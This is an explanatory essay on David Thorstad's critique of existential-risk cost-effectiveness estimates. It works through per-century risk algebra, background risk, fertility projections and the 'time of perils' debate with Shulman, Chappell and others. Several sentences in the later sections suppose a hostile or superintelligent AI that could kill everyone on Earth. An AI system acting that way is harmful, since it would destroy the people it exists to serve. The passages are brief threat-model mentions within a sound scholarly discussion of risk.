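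V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. Suppose a precaution cuts this century's risk to 10% but leaves later centuries at 20%. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving this century. If it does, it gains v for this century and can expect another 4v, because the risk from then on is 20% per century. The future is then worth 0.9 × 5v = 4.5v, so the precaution adds half a century's worth of value.

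In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out because, when it is higher, a precaution is more likely to save humanity but the future it saves is shorter. Halving this century's risk therefore adds 0.5v whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it adds only v.

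Someone who assumes that surviving this century would secure a million more would multiply the extra 10% chance of survival by a million centuries and value the precaution at 100,000v. If the risk really stays at 20%, that value is 200,000 times too high.

The model also undermines a common argument that preventing extinction deserves more money because the risk is high. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% adds 0.05v, while lowering it from 2% to 1% adds 0.5v, so a percentage point is worth ten times as much in the safer world. Removing a percentage point may be easier when the risk is high, but the model does not include costs.

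In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad relaxes some of the assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth 10v, halving this century's 20% risk adds 2.5v. If value grows with the square of time, it adds 22.5v. These gains are still modest, but with a risk of 0.2% per century they would be 250v and about 250,000v. If every century is worth v, halving a 20% risk in all of them would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

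### Surviving for a billion years

Bostrom's estimate of 100 million lives comes from multiplying 10¹⁶ future lives by a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk. This is correct if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years, but not if a precaution lowers only this century's risk by that amount. With a billion people alive at a time, each living for 100 years, and a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century adds an expected five billion future lives, so the precaution adds an expected 50.

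A billion years is ten million centuries, so even a small chance of lasting that long requires extraordinary safety. For a 1% chance,

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 0.01

which gives r ≈ 0.00000046. The average risk would have to be below about 1 in 2 million per century. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for this century is one in six.

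Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading but not strictly false, because a tiny change in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in the risk per century. Later generations would also have to cooperate, and people alive today have little power to make them. If the present generation runs a one in ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

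### The dangers a precaution leaves in place

Humanity could escape an engineered virus and then die out in a nuclear war. Thorstad's main example of ignoring such background risk is a 2017 calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods put the biological risk at 5 to 14 in 100,000 per century. On that estimate, the programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50.

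Thorstad recalculated the cost with other dangers included:

| Total risk per century | Programme lowers biological risk in every century | Programme lowers it only in this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. At a total risk of 1%, the programme is more cost-effective than they are only if its effect is permanent.

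The figures in that cell match the original ones because two changes cancel out. A permanent programme would protect humanity for about 100 centuries on average, with about 100 future centuries at stake in each. Multiplying these gives 10,000 centuries, or the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Their method can still mislead because it estimates the risk and the length of the future separately, even though a higher risk implies a shorter future.

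Some precautions are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if their cost per life saved has been greatly underestimated. Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early surveys for dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved, counting future lives. Even if the true cost were 10,000 times higher, or $1,400, it would be less than the roughly $5,000 it takes to save a life with bed nets. The economist Philip Trammell relies on the asteroid case in the forum discussion started by *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025). Thorstad accepts that asteroid surveys may be worthwhile but considers them a special case. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path much better than anyone can predict the effects of a policy on AI or biotechnology.

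### How many people there will be

Many estimates of what extinction would destroy use the number of people that Earth or the galaxy could support. MacAskill, for example, pictures ten billion people on Earth at any time for another 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. But people in rich countries have fewer children than they could feed. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman has fallen from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3, and in South Korea it was 1.1 in 2022. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, less than a millionth of MacAskill's figure.

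In the discussion Mathers opened, Ryan Greenblatt replies that low fertility will probably not last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad doubts this, because children do not reliably inherit their parents' preference for large families and fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest. Greenblatt also points out that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad's projections do not cover this, and he agrees that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer to the maximum.

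Space settlement would make the future larger, by an amount that depends on how fast settlers spread. In a model by Christian Tarsney, they spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending a million dollars on preventing extinction then does more good than spending it on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers need a thousand years to build up each colony before moving on to the next star, about five light years away. Under this assumption, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

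If populations do not grow back after a disaster, disasters short of extinction matter more. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* explains a measure that divides the proportion of lives lost to a disaster in the long run by the proportion lost in the short run. Extinction always scores 1. A famine that kills 2% of people scores close to zero if the population soon returns to its earlier path, but it scores 1, the same as extinction, if every later generation is 2% smaller.

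### If the danger is temporary

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay constant. It may be high now because people have acquired dangerous technology before learning to control it, and it may later fall permanently to a very low level. This is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from Carl Sagan.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, after which the risk falls permanently to 0.1% per century. A future with that lower risk is worth 999v by the formula above. Humanity has a 64% chance of reaching it (0.8 × 0.8). Halving this century's risk raises the chance to 72%, and an extra 8% chance of 999v is worth about 80v. With constant risk, the same precaution was worth 0.5v.

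If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the later risk is s, the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than fv. The second part multiplies the improvement in the chance of reaching safety by the value of a safe future. For a precaution that halves a 20% risk this century, the formula gives:

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
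|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 8.1v | 80v | 800v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Fifty centuries at 20% risk per century would leave humanity about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, so a slightly better chance of surviving this century would hardly matter.

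### What would bring the risk down

Thorstad sees little evidence for such a large and rapid fall in risk. If new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give few details about how this would reduce the risk. Thorstad considers whether greater unity could reduce it enough. A united humanity would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as China or India. It might therefore consider reducing the risk up to 20 times as important as these countries do, but the risk would have to fall 2,000-fold to go from 20% to 0.01%.

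Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. That is reasonable for climate change, but engineered viruses and AI are dangerous because of advances in technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could deflect one towards it. And countries may spend too little on safety because each would prefer the others to pay.

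Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would survive a virus or hostile AI capable of killing everyone on Earth. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks he underrates the protection colonies would offer, because colonists would probably live behind airlocks and monitor their environment closely, and an accidental catastrophe would be unlikely to reach ten separate colonies.

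Several critics rely on the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, which Thorstad's paper leaves out. In a 2022 comment that Pablo quotes in *Duration of the time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons include cheap detection and sterilisation of dangerous germs, and AI systems that block hostile AI and enforce treaties for billions of years. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a stable state. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the more cautious philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 post suggests that superintelligent AI may be a danger humanity has to survive only once, because a system that spared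 humanity could probably match any hostile one built later.

These arguments make it plausible that the risk would fall, but it is much harder to say how far. A later risk of 0.01% makes the precaution about 100 times as valuable as a later risk of 1%, and none of the proposed mechanisms is specific enough to show which to expect.

### How small a chance is enough

Reducing existential risk may be very valuable even if the time of perils is unlikely. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping one particular danger. Together these reduce the value of preventing that danger only 100-fold. If the future could contain 10⁵² people, as one estimate suggests, the remaining value would still be enormous. The philosopher Richard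 Yetter Chappell similarly argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high.

The algebra partly supports them. Suppose a dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century, so that a safe future is worth about a million centuries. Halving this century's risk would then be worth about 80,000v. Someone who gives this scenario a 1% chance should value the precaution at about 800v. If they give it a 1 in 160,000 chance, it contributes 0.5v, the same as the precaution is worth when the risk is constant.

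Thorstad grants that, under many assumptions, even a one in a million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true can make the value of reducing risk astronomical again. But in a December 2025 post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he asks why anyone should start by giving it a 1% chance. The strong version requires the risk to be high now, to fall within a few centuries, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. He also objects to using the same defence for one assumption after another. If a safe future, a huge population and a particular moral theory each have an independent 1% chance of being right, an estimate that depends on all three must be divided by a million.

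Chappell replied that Thorstad's published paper had called the arguments for the hypothesis only "inconclusive", and that this does not show that the hypothesis has a negligible probability. That is a fair criticism of the paper, but it gives no reason to set the probability at 1%.

Some readers of the 2022 post tried to choose a reasonable starting probability by considering how the risk could have changed over time. Humanity's long survival makes it unlikely that the risk was always 20% per century. If it is 20% now, it must have risen recently, and it could either stay high or fall again. One reader saw no strong reason to think it more likely to stay high than to fall. Another replied that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk is only one of the ways it could fall, and that several simple patterns, such as a steady upward trend or rare sudden changes, would favour it staying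 high.

Uncertainty about the risk can also lead people to undervalue the future. Suppose someone thinks that the risk is constant, and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. Putting the average of about 10% into the formula gives the future a value of about 9v. But the future is worth 4v in one case and 999v in the other, so its expected value is about 500v. Shulman uses the work of the economist Martin Weitzman to argue that the lowest plausible rate matters most over long periods, because humanity is unlikely to last long at the higher ones.

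However, this correction does not make the precaution more valuable. Halving this century's risk adds 0.5v whether the risk is always 20% or always 0.1%. The gain is large only if the risk is high now and low later in the same possible future. One commenter warned against combining the lives saved in a permanently dangerous world with the long future of a permanently safe one.

### Correct algebra and uncertain assumptions

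People could find these mistakes without waiting for a catastrophe. A few lines of algebra show that believing the risk will stay at 20% is inconsistent with believing that halving it this century is worth 100,000v. By contrast, someone who trusts a false safety record is missing information about events.

Overlooking later extinction risks is also peculiar to existential risk, at least among dangers to humanity as a whole. Preventing a flood or a recession is still valuable even though another may follow, but a later extinction would end the benefits of having prevented an earlier one. The closest comparison is the death of one person. A doctor would make the same mistake by assuming that curing an 85-year-old's pneumonia would secure another 50 years of life, but life tables based on millions of deaths would correct it.

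The error about population is more ordinary. Planners can make it when deciding how many schools to build, and each new set of birth statistics helps correct it.

The assumption about future risk is much harder to correct than the algebra, because nobody has survival rates for civilisations. Suppose a pessimist expects a risk of 20% in every century, and an optimist expects 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. They agree about the next 200 years, so neither survival nor extinction in that time would favour one view over the other. Ten further centuries of survival would favour the optimist by about nine to one, but people have to choose today's precautions 1,200 years before that evidence is complete, and if the pessimist is right, humanity probably won't survive that long.
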